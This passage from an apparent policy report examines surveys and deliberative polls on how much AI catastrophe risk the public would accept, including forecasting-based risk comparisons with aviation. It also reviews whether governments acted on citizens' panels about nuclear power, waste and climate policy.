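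The hardest objection is that some people bear the risk and get nothing for it. In the obesity survey, the person who might die was also the one who would lose weight. Any patient who disliked that trade-off could refuse the implant after approval, but nobody can opt out of the risk from an AI-assisted pandemic. Under the formula for maximum acceptable risk, a person who gets no benefit would accept no added risk, because 0 / 0.3 is 0. Even a well-designed survey of an AI system's users can't show what everyone else would accept.

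Nuclear regulators cap the risk to each individual, whether or not that person uses the electricity. But individual caps suit dangers that stay near one site. If all 8 billion people faced the annual risk of 1 in a million that British officials call broadly acceptable, 8,000 would be expected to die each year. The Health and Safety Executive later added a limit for large accidents, under which an accident that kills 50 or more people is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. California's AI law defines catastrophe at a similar scale but sets no limit on its frequency.

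A risk limit of zero for everyone who doesn't benefit from an activity isn't workable, since it would ground every aircraft that flies over somebody's house. Most people accept some risks from their neighbours' activities because they impose similar risks in return, or because they had a say in the rules. A survey that adds up each person's private trade-offs can't determine whether AI companies could offer the world a comparable bargain, because that is a question about fairness between people. People would have to debate it with others who stand to gain or lose more than they do.

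## What risk people accept from AI, in surveys and after deliberation

Researchers have asked the public about a few trade-offs involving AI risk, mostly in surveys that people answered alone, without hearing other people's arguments. The most explicit questions come from the 2025 round of the Australian Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence (SARA), which 933 people answered. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) reports that 94% expected AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. About 80% would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of a catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority supported even a 50-year delay. Half would refuse a 1% risk of catastrophe even if AI solved climate change and added 20 years to people's lives.

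### What the Australian answers imply

The question about a 1% risk comes close to measuring maximum acceptable risk. If everyone who didn't refuse the risk would accept it, the median person would accept a risk of up to about 1% in exchange for that package of benefits. The median limit is lower if some of them were unsure.

Refusing is very cautious by a simple count of years of life. Twenty extra years for 8 billion people comes to 160 billion years. If people have 40 years left on average, a 1% chance of killing everyone is an expected loss of 3.2 billion years. But the count leaves out future generations, and people may reasonably think that extinction is worse than the sum of the deaths. Respondents may also have doubted that AI would deliver the benefits, and we can't tell these reasons apart from the answers to one question.

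The 94% figure seems to imply a much stricter limit. Airliners kill about 150 people a year, or 11,250 over 75 years. A catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity (800 million people) would have the same expected toll if its probability were 0.0014%, or about 1 in 71,000, which is some 700 times lower than 1%. Yet if everyone answered both questions, at least 44% of respondents wanted aviation-level safety but did not refuse the 1% bargain.

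These people weren't necessarily confused. Someone who hears "AI systems" may think of a self-driving car or a medical chatbot, and "aviation safety standards" may suggest inspections and licences more than a death rate. The 1% question also involved enormous benefits. The 94% is good evidence that Australians want strict safety rules for AI, but weak evidence that they support any particular limit on risk.

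The question about delay shows that people would wait at least ten years to cut the risk by 4.5 percentage points, but not what risk they would tolerate. Someone who supports the delay may still find the remaining 0.5% far too high. Respondents also had to work out for themselves who would lose from waiting, such as patients with diseases that AI might have helped to cure. In a comment on *Australians are concerned about AI risks*, a post about the 2024 round of SARA, someone who appears to be one of the researchers accepts that more salient trade-offs might have changed people's answers.

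### Where "4,000 times" comes from

Noetel also claims that AI is at least 4,000 times as risky as flying, the equivalent of five airliners crashing every day. That would be about 600,000 deaths a year. The article doesn't show the calculation, but the forecasts it cites match those from a tournament the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* explains that the participants included experts on particular risks and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. The tournament defined a catastrophe as an event that killed more than 10% of humanity within five years.

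Combining the tournament's median forecasts with a world population of 8 billion gives almost exactly Noetel's figures. The calculation below assumes that a catastrophe short of extinction kills 10% of humanity, and it spreads the expected deaths evenly over 75 years.

| Step | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Chance of extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
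| Expected deaths from extinction | 30.4 million | 240 million |
| Expected deaths from lesser catastrophes | 14 million | 72 million |
| Expected deaths per year | 592,000 | 4.16 million |
| Multiple of 150 aviation deaths | about 3,900 | about 28,000 |

The aviation figure of 150 is a count of people who died, while the 592,000 is the forecast probability of an event that has never happened, multiplied by an assumed death toll and divided by an arbitrary number of years. Noetel writes that Australians "currently face" this level of risk, but the superforecasters expected very little of this risk to come soon. They gave AI a 0.01% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. If a catastrophe killed 800 million people, that would mean 80,000 expected deaths over eight years, or 10,000 a year, which is about 67 times the aviation figure.

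The forecasts were also made before ChatGPT was released, and the experts' figure is seven times the superforecasters'. But the broad conclusion would hold even if the superforecasters had overestimated the danger a hundredfold, because the expected deaths from AI would still be about 39 times those from flying. The precise multiple is unreliable, especially as a measure of how far AI exceeds the risk that the public would accept.

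### How wording affects answers about small risks

The results of Australian polls about AI depend heavily on the question. In October 2025, Roy Morgan surveyed 3,543 people by text message, and 61% of men and 69% of women said that AI creates more problems than it solves. The Minderoo Foundation's *AI attitudes report February 2026* (2026) describes an online survey of 2,010 people in which 46% said AI's risks outweigh its benefits. Public opinion probably didn't change that much in a few months, but the pollsters worded their questions differently and reached people in different ways.

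Answers about extinction depend just as much on how the question is asked. A quarter of Roy Morgan's respondents said AI presents a risk of human extinction in the next 20 years, while about a third of those in SARA's 2024 round thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within 50 years. Neither result shows what probability respondents assign to extinction. Someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand could truthfully say there is a risk, or say no because the chance seems too small to mention.

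The word "catastrophe" covers an even wider range. In the forecasting tournament it meant at least 800 million deaths. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, first counted financial losses of $10 billion or more as catastrophic, then raised the minimum to $100 billion because pilot testing showed that estimates of AI's current damage already exceeded the lower figure. Refusing a 1% risk of losing $100 billion takes far more caution than refusing a 1% risk of losing a tenth of humanity, and a survey that doesn't define "catastrophe" will mix the two.

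Some answer scales can't record a small probability. In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024), US voters and experts rated the likelihood of 18 risks on a slider from 0 to 100%, with a mark at every 20%. If the slider moved in whole percentages, anyone who believed a risk was 1 in 10,000 had to answer either zero or at least 1%, which is a hundred times too high. The 272 experts could express uncertainty better, since each divided 100 points between five levels of severity, but whole points can't represent a probability between zero and 1% either.

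Framing may have affected the question about delay, as it did when people chose between surgery and radiation. Cutting the risk of a catastrophe from 5% to 0.5% sounds far more impressive than the equivalent increase in the chance of avoiding one, from 95% to 99.5%. If SARA's researchers had given each version to a random half of the respondents, they could have measured how much of the 80% support for a delay came from the framing.

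They could also have checked whether answers changed with the size of the risk, as the FDA's obesity survey did, by offering three random groups the same benefits at different risks (1%, 0.1% and 0.01%). If half of each group refused, people would be rejecting the idea of a catastrophe whatever its probability, and the answers wouldn't show that their limit was near 1%.

Some disagreements between experts and the public would remain even with better wording. For *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) asked 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts to rate scenarios such as AI creating many jobs or considering humans a threat. Each person rated a random 15 of 71 scenarios for likelihood, risk, benefit and overall value. The experts rated the scenarios as more likely, less risky and more beneficial than the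 public did. They also gave risk less weight relative to benefit when judging a scenario's overall value.

The difference in how experts and the public weigh risks and benefits matters for thresholds because better information might not remove it. Information could in principle resolve a disagreement that was only about the size of the risk. But Brauner and colleagues' results suggest that an expert and a layperson who agreed about a technology's risks and benefits might still disagree about whether it was worth having. These results are ratings on scales, so they can't be converted into a tolerable probability of harm.

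### What people wanted from chatbots

Deliberation gives people time to work through questions like these, if the organisers ask them. Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab has run most of the large deliberative polls on AI, several of them with Meta. In October 2023, the lab and Meta brought together 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to discuss how chatbots should behave (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024, *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*).

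The polling firm YouGov interviewed 16,344 members of its online panels, and about a third expressed interest in taking part. The organisers invited 3,974 of the interested people and kept another 1,502 as a control group, of whom 1,108 answered both questionnaires. Drawing the controls from the same pool was sensible because it avoided comparing enthusiasts with people who didn't care.

Over a weekend, the participants met by video in small groups to discuss 38 proposals. Software moderated the discussions by managing the queue of speakers, prompting quiet people to talk and intervening if anyone was uncivil. The table gives the share of participants in favour before and after the weekend.

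| Proposal | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use past conversations without informing the user | 42% → 30% | 34% → 25% | 45% → 38% | 44% → 34% |
| Use them if the user is informed and can delete them | 77% → 83% | 78% → 81% | 75% → 88% | 67% → 78% |
| Use the user's online activity to personalise replies | 70% → 65% | 33% → 32% | 57% → 59% | 47% → 43% |
| Use online activity with the user's permission | 84% → 83% | 59% → 58% | 72% → 80% | 68% → 71% |
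| Make information chatbots predictable, not edgy | 71% → 76% | 63% → 75% | 70% → 75% | 71% → 76% |

Support differed most between proposals. Before deliberation, 33% of German participants supported using people's online activity, and 59% supported it if people were asked for permission. The weekend of deliberation changed German support for either version by less than one point. Participants mostly arrived thinking that companies may use personal data if users agree, and they kept that view.

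In Spain and the United States, deliberation did reverse opinion on using past conversations without informing the user. More people favoured this than opposed it beforehand, but more opposed than favoured it afterwards. American opposition rose from 36% to 52%.

Elsewhere, much of the change came from people who had started without a view. German support for predictable information chatbots rose by 11.8 points while "do not know" answers fell by 11.4, and the share who disagreed barely changed. Individuals may have moved in several directions, but the totals are what we would expect if undecided people had come to support the chatbots. Reporting only the rise in support might suggest that opponents had changed their minds.

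The share of participants who thought AI's impact was positive also rose by 4 to 9 points, to 82% in Brazil and 54% in the United States. Agreement that chatbots repeat biases in their training data rose by more than 11 points in both the United States and Spain, so learning about this risk evidently didn't make people more hostile to AI overall.

All of these are changes in the participants' answers, without subtracting any change in the control group, which the organisers analysed separately. Chang and colleagues attribute to the deliberations a rise of 7 to 12 points in the share of participants who had used a chatbot, but some of them would have tried ChatGPT in the autumn of 2023 anyway.

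### AI agents and Colorado's law

Meta's October 2024 forum turned to AI agents, which can carry out tasks for a user as well as answer questions. According to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis [April 2025]* (2025), nearly 900 people took part in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey, with another 1,033 in the control group. Participants discussed how far agents should act on their own initiative, how much they should adapt to each user and how human they should seem. The trade-offs concerned consent and transparency, as they had a year earlier.

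The November 2025 forum dealt more directly with risk. Cohere, Microsoft, Oracle, PayPal and DoorDash joined Meta as partners, and 503 people from the United States and India took part. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favoured using agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones. They were more open to the riskier uses if agents came with safeguards for privacy or user control. One such safeguard, which Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* also mentions, is requiring the user's approval before an agent completes an action.

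This resembles what people wanted from chatbots in 2023, and people who hadn't deliberated gave much the same answer. The Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports a survey in which around eight in ten preferred agents that ask first in high-stakes settings, even if this makes them slower. The two results are not fully independent, because the non-profit was also a partner in the forum and, according to its *Frontier AI Agents with collective input*, developed a round of its surveys alongside the forum. Still, the preference for final approval looks widespread, and there is little reason to think deliberation created it.

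Final approval is a reasonable safeguard when the person who approves an action also bears the risk and can recognise a mistake. Someone about to pay a bill can check the amount, but a patient may be unable to tell whether an agent has chosen the right dose, and people who must approve fifty actions a day may stop reading them. Final approval also doesn't prevent deliberate misuse, because an attacker who wanted help with a weapon would approve every step. The forum's main finding therefore doesn't extend to the catastrophic risks that companies' thresholds are meant to cover.

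In the remaining poll, held in October 2025, Stanford asked people about the proposals in Colorado's law on consumer AI rather than about a company's products. The law regulates software that helps make decisions about people, for example in employment or housing. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* lists 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. The participants discussed AI in the workplace, health care and housing, the rights of consumers, and the legal duties of companies that develop and use these systems.

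Legislators could use such a poll more directly than a forum about chatbots, because it covered proposals in an actual law. But 52 people is a very small sample. Even if they were chosen perfectly at random, a result of 50% would have a margin of error of about 14 points either way, compared with about 7 for the national group.

### No poll asked for a tolerable probability

None of these polls appears to have asked how likely a harm may be before it becomes unacceptable. The 38 proposals from 2023 fall under twelve questions on topics such as privacy, offensive replies and romantic relationships with chatbots, and none of these questions is about the probability of harm. The guiding questions of the two forums on agents are about how people should use agents, where agents add value and how agents should interact with users. The Colorado poll dealt with rights and duties. Stanford and Meta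 have since run another forum on wearable AI devices, with 550 people in the United States and India, and it also dealt with user control and privacy (the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *AI Wearables*).

The omission makes the results on high-risk tasks hard to apply. Suppose that an agent sends one payment in 1,000 to the wrong account, and that users who must approve each payment catch nine out of ten of these errors. One payment in 10,000 would still go to the wrong account. The 2025 participants supported the approval step, but we can't tell from their answers whether they would accept the remaining errors, or whether they would want a stricter limit for wrong doses of medicine than for wrong payments. A company could add the step without reducing the agent's error rate and still truthfully claim to have followed the public's advice.

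SARA asked respondents about probabilities, but they didn't deliberate. Nobody has yet combined the two on a large scale by giving a representative group a defined catastrophe, a range of estimates and time to debate what chance of it they would accept.

### Whether the changes in opinion can be trusted

Organisers who did so would inherit some weaknesses of the existing polls, starting with who decides what people discuss. In 2023, Meta chose the four countries, all of which have many Meta users. The companies' questions about agents assumed that people would use them. Academics and civil society groups checked the 2025 briefing materials for balance and accuracy, which helps protect against slanted answers, but such reviewers don't usually get to replace the questions.

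The sample may also have been friendlier to AI than the public. About 60% of the participants in 2023 had already used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot, less than a year after ChatGPT's release. YouGov weighted the results by age, gender and education (and by race in the United States), but evidently not by chatbot use. Chang and colleagues found that non-users were generally more cautious where the two groups differed. If the forum had too many chatbot users, its results probably make the public seem more permissive than it is, although discussion narrowed the gap between users and non-users.

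Attendance is another problem, because only 39% of those invited took part, while 74% of the control group answered the second questionnaire. People who spend a weekend discussing chatbots may be more willing to change their minds than people who only fill in a questionnaire. The organisers sent the second questionnaire only to invitees who attended. If they had sent it to all invitees, they could have compared two groups that differed only in whether they were invited.

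Some of the smaller changes are probably noise. With 38 proposals in four countries, there are 152 changes to test, and about eight would pass the usual test of statistical significance by chance even if deliberation had no effect. This is a good reason to ignore an isolated change of a few points in one country. It doesn't cast doubt on the shift against using conversations without telling users, which was large and went the same way in all four countries.

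Researchers can't tell from a control group alone, however good, which part of the weekend changed people's minds, because its members neither read the briefing nor joined a discussion. Adding a third group that only read the briefing would help. If support rose by 12 points among participants, 9 among readers and 2 among controls, the briefing would account for 7 points of the 10-point effect and the discussions and expert panels for the other 3. This distinction would be crucial for a panel on catastrophic risk, because its briefing would have to give a probability, and people told the tournament's 2% would be considering a very different problem from people told its 12%.

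People may also conform to their group. Members of a group that already leans one way tend to hear more arguments for that side, and those who disagree may keep quiet. Deliberative polls reduce this pressure because participants answer the final questionnaire individually. The 2023 results also give some evidence against simple conformity. In Spain and the United States, more participants initially favoured than opposed letting chatbots use conversations without informing anyone, but they did not become keener on it, as they would have if they had just followed the more common view.

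That doesn't rule out pressure within particular groups. A persuasive speaker could change the views of a dozen people without affecting the national average much. Organisers could check by comparing the small groups. If people in groups that began with more supporters ended up more supportive than similar people in other groups, their fellow members probably influenced them.

No one knows how long the changes last. The control groups in Meta's forums answered only two questionnaires, which can't distinguish a lasting change from one that fades within a month. A third questionnaire six months later would help if the control group answered it too. AI changes quickly, so people might revise their views because of new products or an accident in the news. Without a control group, this would look as if the effect of deliberation had worn off.

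A change in opinion that fades may still be useful, but only for a decision that people make once. Juries, for example, decide cases on what they understood at the trial, and nobody asks jurors a year later whether they still remember the evidence. A company's claim that its threshold reflects what an informed public would think becomes weaker if informed people later change their minds.

### A talk about extinction at Harvard

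In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience of a March 2026 event at Harvard University that lacked these protections. The event was about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that argues that superhuman AI would cause human extinction. Soares, who co-wrote the book and heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes. Kestin, a Harvard physics lecturer, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

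About 180 people attended, and 89 of them answered both questionnaires. They estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, assuming that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this exaggerates the change because people chose among seven ranges, and the median moved up by only one, from "40–60%" to "60–80%". Most people (54 of the 89) stayed in the same range, while 29 moved up and 6 moved down.

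The makeup of the audience affected the result much more than the talk did. Before the talk, 93% of the audience already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and 96% agreed afterwards. In a 2023 poll, 70% of US voters agreed with the same statement, as did about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. The dates differ, and AI advanced a great deal in between, but the gap between this audience and either of the other groups is many times larger than the three-point gain during the evening. An organiser who wanted a particular answer could largely produce it by choosing whom to invite.

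The speaker still had an effect, especially on people new to the subject. Among the 15 who said they had heard only a little about the arguments before, 9 moved up, none moved down, and the average rise was 12 percentage points. Among the 32 who had heard a great deal, the average rise was 3 points. None of the ten self-described experts moved up, and two moved down. But Kestin and Soares asked about familiarity only after the event, so people impressed by the talk may have concluded that they hadn't known much beforehand.

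The study had no control group, but news or chance is unlikely to have moved so many people in the same direction within about an hour. More likely, the arguments persuaded them, or they felt they ought to report a higher number after hearing the case for it. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that social pressure may have contributed, even though the questionnaires were anonymous. People also became more confident, especially the newcomers. They may have understood the issue better, but spending an hour mainly on one side's case can also make people more confident.

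The audience estimated the size of a risk but never said how much risk they would accept, so the event provides no evidence about tolerance. It is still a useful warning about panels chosen by lot. Most of their members would know little about AI risk, like the 15 newcomers, who changed their estimates the most. A panel that heard mainly from Soares might settle on a much stricter threshold than one that heard mainly from an AI company, even if both panels held the same values and would accept the same probability of harm.

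## Whether governments act on citizens' panels about hazards

A balanced, well-informed panel on AI risk would achieve little if the people who set the threshold ignored it. Governments and power companies have more experience of consulting citizens' panels about energy, where people must also weigh a benefit against a danger or a cost, such as reactors, radioactive waste or higher bills. Each of the five cases below includes some record of what the sponsor wanted or expected beforehand, so readers can judge roughly whether the panel changed the outcome.

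### Texas: paying more for wind power

Between 1996 and 1998, eight Texas electricity companies held deliberative polls of their customers. State rules required the companies to consult the public about how to meet future demand, but not to follow the public's advice. The Center for Deliberative Democracy's *Energy Choices* (2010) reports that, on average, the share of participants willing to pay more each month for wind and solar power rose from 52% to 84%. In Houston, most participants were unwilling to pay anything extra at the start, but by the end most said they would pay at least $6.50 a month (UT Austin's *Houston residents show dramatic shift in opinion about future energy sources* (1998)). These answers were not binding, and the Center, which reported the average, promotes deliberative polling.

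The companies and their regulator evidently took the answers seriously. *Listening to Customers*, a report from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, finds that neither had expected the results, that both changed their plans, and that the polls helped bring about 1,000 megawatts of renewable energy projects. In 1999 the state passed a law requiring another 2,000 megawatts within ten years.

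Texas would probably have built wind farms eventually without the deliberative polls. The Texas Tribune's *How Public Got Behind TX Wind Power* (2013) describes a newsletter from spring 1996, before the first poll, reporting that Governor George W. Bush wanted state agencies to pay attention to renewable energy. The National Civic League's *Deliberative Polling and the Rise of Wind Power in Texas* adds that equipment became cheaper and that ranchers and oil producers saw they could make money from wind. But The Texas Tribune also credits the polls with winning over Pat Wood, who chaired the state's utility regulator, so the polls plausibly sped up the change. Regulators took part in the events alongside customers, which may have persuaded them more than the percentages alone would have.

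### South Korea: finishing two reactors

Moon Jae-in became president in 2017 after promising to halt construction of two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. His government set up a committee to consult a citizens' panel instead of cancelling the reactors, and said it would accept the panel's answer (*South Korea to push ahead with nuclear power plants*, 2017). The company building the reactors stopped work for three months, at an expected cost of 100 billion won, or $88 million (World Nuclear News, *Citizens recommend completion of Korean units*).

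Participedia reports that the organisers invited 500 people and 471 stayed to the end. Participants received a 70-page sourcebook with a chapter written by each side, and met for a final three days in October. In the last survey, 59.5% wanted to finish the reactors and 40.5% wanted to abandon them. A random sample of that size has a margin of error of about 4.4 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the majority. Moon ordered work to resume and asked those who had supported his election pledge to respect the result (World Nuclear News' *South Korean president accepts public decision*).

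President Moon did the opposite of what he had promised voters, which is good evidence that the panel influenced him. However, he may have wanted a way out of his promise to cancel the reactors. They were 29.5% complete and had already cost 1.6 trillion won ($1.4 billion), according to Nuclear Engineering International, and if he had been determined to cancel them, he wouldn't have needed a panel. Without one, he would have had to either write off that money or break his promise with nobody to share the blame, and it isn't clear which he would have chosen.

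The Diplomat's *South Korea's Nuclear Energy Debate* (2017) criticises the process for allowing too little time and neglecting people who lived near the plant. Even a representative national sample of 471 people would normally include only about ten residents of Ulsan, the nearest large city, giving them very little weight.

Just over half of the participants also wanted the country to rely less on nuclear power, and Moon kept his plan to phase it out. His successor, Yoon Suk-yeol, abandoned that plan in 2022. The panel's recommendation on the two reactors lasted longer than its recommendation on energy policy, perhaps because a new government can drop a policy more easily than a nearly finished power station.

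### South Australia: storing other countries' nuclear waste

In May 2016 a royal commission reported on whether South Australia should expand its nuclear industry. The state government was considering a plan to earn money by importing 138,000 tonnes of high-level radioactive waste and a large volume of less dangerous waste. The government began what it called the biggest consultation in the state's history. According to the South Australian Hansard (2016), a jury of 50 citizens first identified the waste facility as the commission's most significant proposal.

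A second jury of about 350 people then considered under what circumstances, if any, the state could accept the waste. They met for six days over three weekends and heard more than 100 witnesses (World Nuclear News' *Citizens' Jury says no to South Australian waste disposal*). About two-thirds said the state should not accept it under any circumstances. They doubted the plan's safety and economics, did not trust the government to run or regulate the facility, and emphasised the objections of Aboriginal communities (SBS's *Jury knocks back SA nuclear dump proposal*).

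The government had treated the jury as one part of its consultation and had not agreed to be bound by it. The premier, Jay Weatherill, signalled that the debate was not over and that he had to consider all community views (The New Daily's *SA citizen’s jury vote against storing nuclear waste* (2016)). Within days, the opposition Liberal Party said it opposed the plan. Weatherill offered a referendum if both main parties would support the idea, but they never did. In 2017 he called the plan dead and said his party would not pursue it in government, according to a post on the activist website Linksunten.

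In the week after the verdict, the head of the state's main business group said, "Between the Liberals and the citizens' jury, the thing is dead." The Liberals' influence is hard to separate from the jury's. A waste store would have to operate for decades under governments of both parties, so the Liberals could probably have stopped it alone. But they turned against it only after the jury had shown that a large majority of informed citizens would support them. Without the jury, the government would probably have pursued the plan for longer.

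### Japan: three options for nuclear power

After the Fukushima accident of March 2011, Japan's government reviewed its energy policy and proposed three options for 2030, in which nuclear power would supply 0%, 15%, or 20 to 25% of the country's electricity. It had supplied 26% in 2010. The Cabinet Secretariat published a timetable that scheduled a national debate for July 2012 and a decision for August. The government had promised to listen to the public before deciding, but not to adopt the most popular option.

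As part of a debate over energy policy in 2012, Japan's government commissioned a deliberative poll of 286 people, held in Tokyo on 4 and 5 August. The Japan Times' *Nuclear option nixed by 50 on energy policy poll* (2012) reports that support for the zero-nuclear option was 32.6% in the first survey, 41.1% after participants had studied the briefing materials, and 46.7% at the end. Most of the increase (8.5 of 14.1 points) therefore came before participants met to discuss the question. Large protests against nuclear power that summer may explain part of this early increase. At the end, 16% chose the 15% nuclear option and 13% chose the highest one, while the rest supported more than one option (Eco-Business' *Japan citizens favor zero nuclear in debate over energy options*).

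The government had expected the middle option to win, according to *Support for nuke-free Japan defies government calculations*. In September it announced that it would aim to end nuclear power in the 2030s, though the cabinet did not formally adopt the whole strategy. PA Times' *Energy Solutions* presents the pledge as a response to the poll. But tens of thousands of people had also submitted written comments, most demanding an end to nuclear power, and an election was approaching. The poll may have helped by showing that the demand didn't come only from activists, but the government might well have made a similar pledge without it.

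The pledge lasted about three months. The governing party lost the election in December 2012, its successor dropped the goal, and in 2015 Japan set a target of 20 to 22% nuclear power for 2030. That target falls within the range that only 13% of participants had chosen.

### France: 149 proposals on climate change

The French Citizens' Convention for Climate had a much broader task. A planned rise in fuel tax had set off the "yellow vest" protests in 2018, and President Emmanuel Macron responded by convening 150 citizens chosen by lot. He asked them how to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from their 1990 level by 2030 "in a spirit of social justice". He promised to submit their proposals "without filter" to parliament or a referendum, or to apply them directly.

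The citizens in France's climate convention met over nine months and produced 149 proposals. President Macron committed to 146 of them, according to the IEA's *Citizen's Climate Convention in France*. But ministers negotiated over the proposals with lobbyists and others, and the climate bill that went to parliament in 2021 included fewer than half of them, as DW reported.

Estimates of the Convention's influence depend on what researchers count. The Deliberative Democracy Digest's *The promises and disappointments of the French Citizens’ Convention for Climate* counted the bill and the government's direct measures in 2021. It found that the government had accepted 10% of the proposals unchanged, accepted 37% in weaker or modified form, and rejected 53%. Averchenkova, Koehl and Smith (2025), in *Policy Impact of the French Citizens’ Convention for the Climate*, found that France had by then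 implemented 20% as written and 51% in modified form. The government preferred incentives to regulation and responded better to detailed proposals.

Neither count shows what France would have done without the Convention. Pfeffer (2026), in *Do Minipublics Enhance Effective Democratic Decision-Making*, tried to find this out using documents and interviews and surveys of experts, including officials who had worked on the policies. Pfeffer found that about a third of the recommendations had influenced a decision, often in a weakened form. If both studies covered the same proposals, the Convention influenced fewer than half of those that France has at least partly implemented.

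The Convention has had far more influence than other climate assemblies, yet many French people regard it as a failure. Macron's promise raised the standard by which they judged the result. The promise also drew the press and campaigners into the argument, and Pfeffer thinks their pressure made the government adopt more than it otherwise would have.

### How many proposals governments adopt

These five cases are famous partly because the panels gave surprising answers, so they may not be typical. Font, Smith and colleagues (*Cherry-picking participation*, 2017) followed 571 proposals from 39 local participation processes in Spain between 2007 and 2011. Most of the processes were participatory budgets, planning exercises, advisory councils and the like, rather than citizens' panels. They sampled up to 20 proposals from each process and used official records and interviews to find out what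 had happened to them. Local authorities had fully implemented 35% of the proposals, partly implemented or modified about 31%, and rejected or abandoned a similar share.

The authorities were more likely to implement some kinds of proposal than others. The table shows the chance of full implementation that the researchers' statistical model predicts for different kinds.

| Kind of proposal | If yes | If no |
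|---|---|---|
| Governing politicians and officials fully support it | 46% | 17% |
| It challenges existing policy or practice | 26% | 42% |
| It comes from a participatory budget | 51% | 30% |

Expensive proposals were about 20 percentage points more likely to fail than cheap ones. Proposals from processes with facilitators, outside experts and high-quality information were rejected almost 20 percentage points less often than those from processes with none of these. A town's size, wealth and previous experience of participation made no detectable difference.

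The overall figures are probably too favourable, because badly run processes often leave no records and many of the informants worked for the authorities. Font and colleagues also accept that authorities would have carried out many of the proposals anyway, so the 46% may partly reflect plans officials already had, as with the transport panel in Brussels.

Pfeffer's larger study covers 488 recommendations from climate assemblies in France, Germany, Austria, Scotland, the United Kingdom as a whole and the city-state of Berlin. About two-thirds were more ambitious than government policy, so they could have changed it. But almost all of the influence on policy was in France. Three of the other assemblies had none, and two had very little. Of the recommendations that had no effect, governments ignored or rejected about six in ten, and the rest added little to what governments were already doing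 or planning.

Tracing influence in this way requires judgement, since nobody can observe what a government would have done otherwise. Pfeffer found no case in which a recommendation stopped a government's plan or fundamentally changed its position. This finding still matters for AI, because a panel that set a stricter risk threshold than a company wanted would be trying to do both. A panel in South Australia helped to stop a plan, but that plan was the only item on its agenda.

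### What makes uptake more likely

The five cases differ in what the sponsor had promised, how narrow the question was and what it would cost to follow the answer.

| Case | Promise | Question | Cost of following the answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | To consult | How to meet future demand | Moderate, and customers would pay | Companies and regulator changed course |
| South Korea | To accept the result | Whether to finish two reactors | Low, since much of the money was spent | Government complied |
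| South Australia | To consult | Whether to accept foreign waste | Loss of possible income | Government gave up the plan within a year |
| Japan | To decide after the debate | Which of three nuclear shares to adopt | High | Government largely agreed, then its successor reversed course |
| France | To pass on proposals "without filter" | How to cut emissions fairly | High for the boldest proposals | Government adopted many, mostly weakened |

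All five sponsors consulted the public while the decision was still open, so it is impossible to tell from these cases how much that timing matters. However, a panel can hardly change a decision that is already final.

A promise to a citizens' panel helps if the person who makes it can keep it. Pfeffer concludes that political context and leadership may matter more than an assembly's design, and attributes the French results mainly to Macron, who gave the citizens an unusually strong mandate and told his government to draft legislation from their proposals. Pfeffer and Newig's *Political embedding of climate assemblies* describes how a Green minister in Berlin promised to "comply or explain" and used the city's assembly to put pressure on coalition partners. The partners had made no such promise, and the assembly had minimal influence. An AI company's policy team could likewise promise to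 follow a panel's recommendations and then find that the chief executive disagreed.

Narrow questions make it harder for a government to adopt only the recommendations it likes. Moon could finish the reactors or not, whereas Macron could adopt dozens of proposals, drop the boldest and still claim to have acted. But whoever narrows the question controls what the panel may decide. The South Australian jury kept some of that control because the words "if any" in its question allowed it to reject the whole idea.

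Cost is the explanation for whether governments act on a panel's recommendations that has the best statistical support, from the Spanish data, and it also fits most of the cases. In South Korea, following the panel's recommendation kept the country from wasting money it had already spent. In Japan, it meant replacing about a quarter of the electricity supply, and the policy was dropped after a change of government. AI companies would therefore probably accept a panel's request to publish their risk estimates more readily than a limit that delayed a profitable model.

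Five cases are too few to separate the effects of these conditions, especially as they tend to occur together. For example, a government can safely promise to follow a panel's recommendation when the question is narrow and it expects the recommendation to cost little to carry out.

### Whether governments only ask when they expect to agree

A more sceptical view, for which there is some evidence, is that governments convene panels when they expect a convenient answer. Japan's government expected the 15% option to win. Green, in *South Australian Citizens' Jury rejects nuclear waste dump plan*, calls the jury part of an attempt to "manufacture support" for the waste plan. Green campaigned against the plan, but Weatherill's reluctance to accept the verdict also suggests he had hoped for a different one. Some observers suspected that Macron wanted the Convention to endorse a carbon tax.

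If these governments expected their panels to agree with them, they were wrong. Japanese participants preferred zero nuclear power, South Australians rejected storing nuclear waste, and the French citizens declined to propose a national carbon tax even though many of the experts who addressed them recommended one. The Texas results surprised the companies that had paid for the polls. In South Korea, the panel contradicted the president's election promise, although that may have suited him. Sponsors can choose the question and timing, but in these cases those choices did not guarantee a particular answer.

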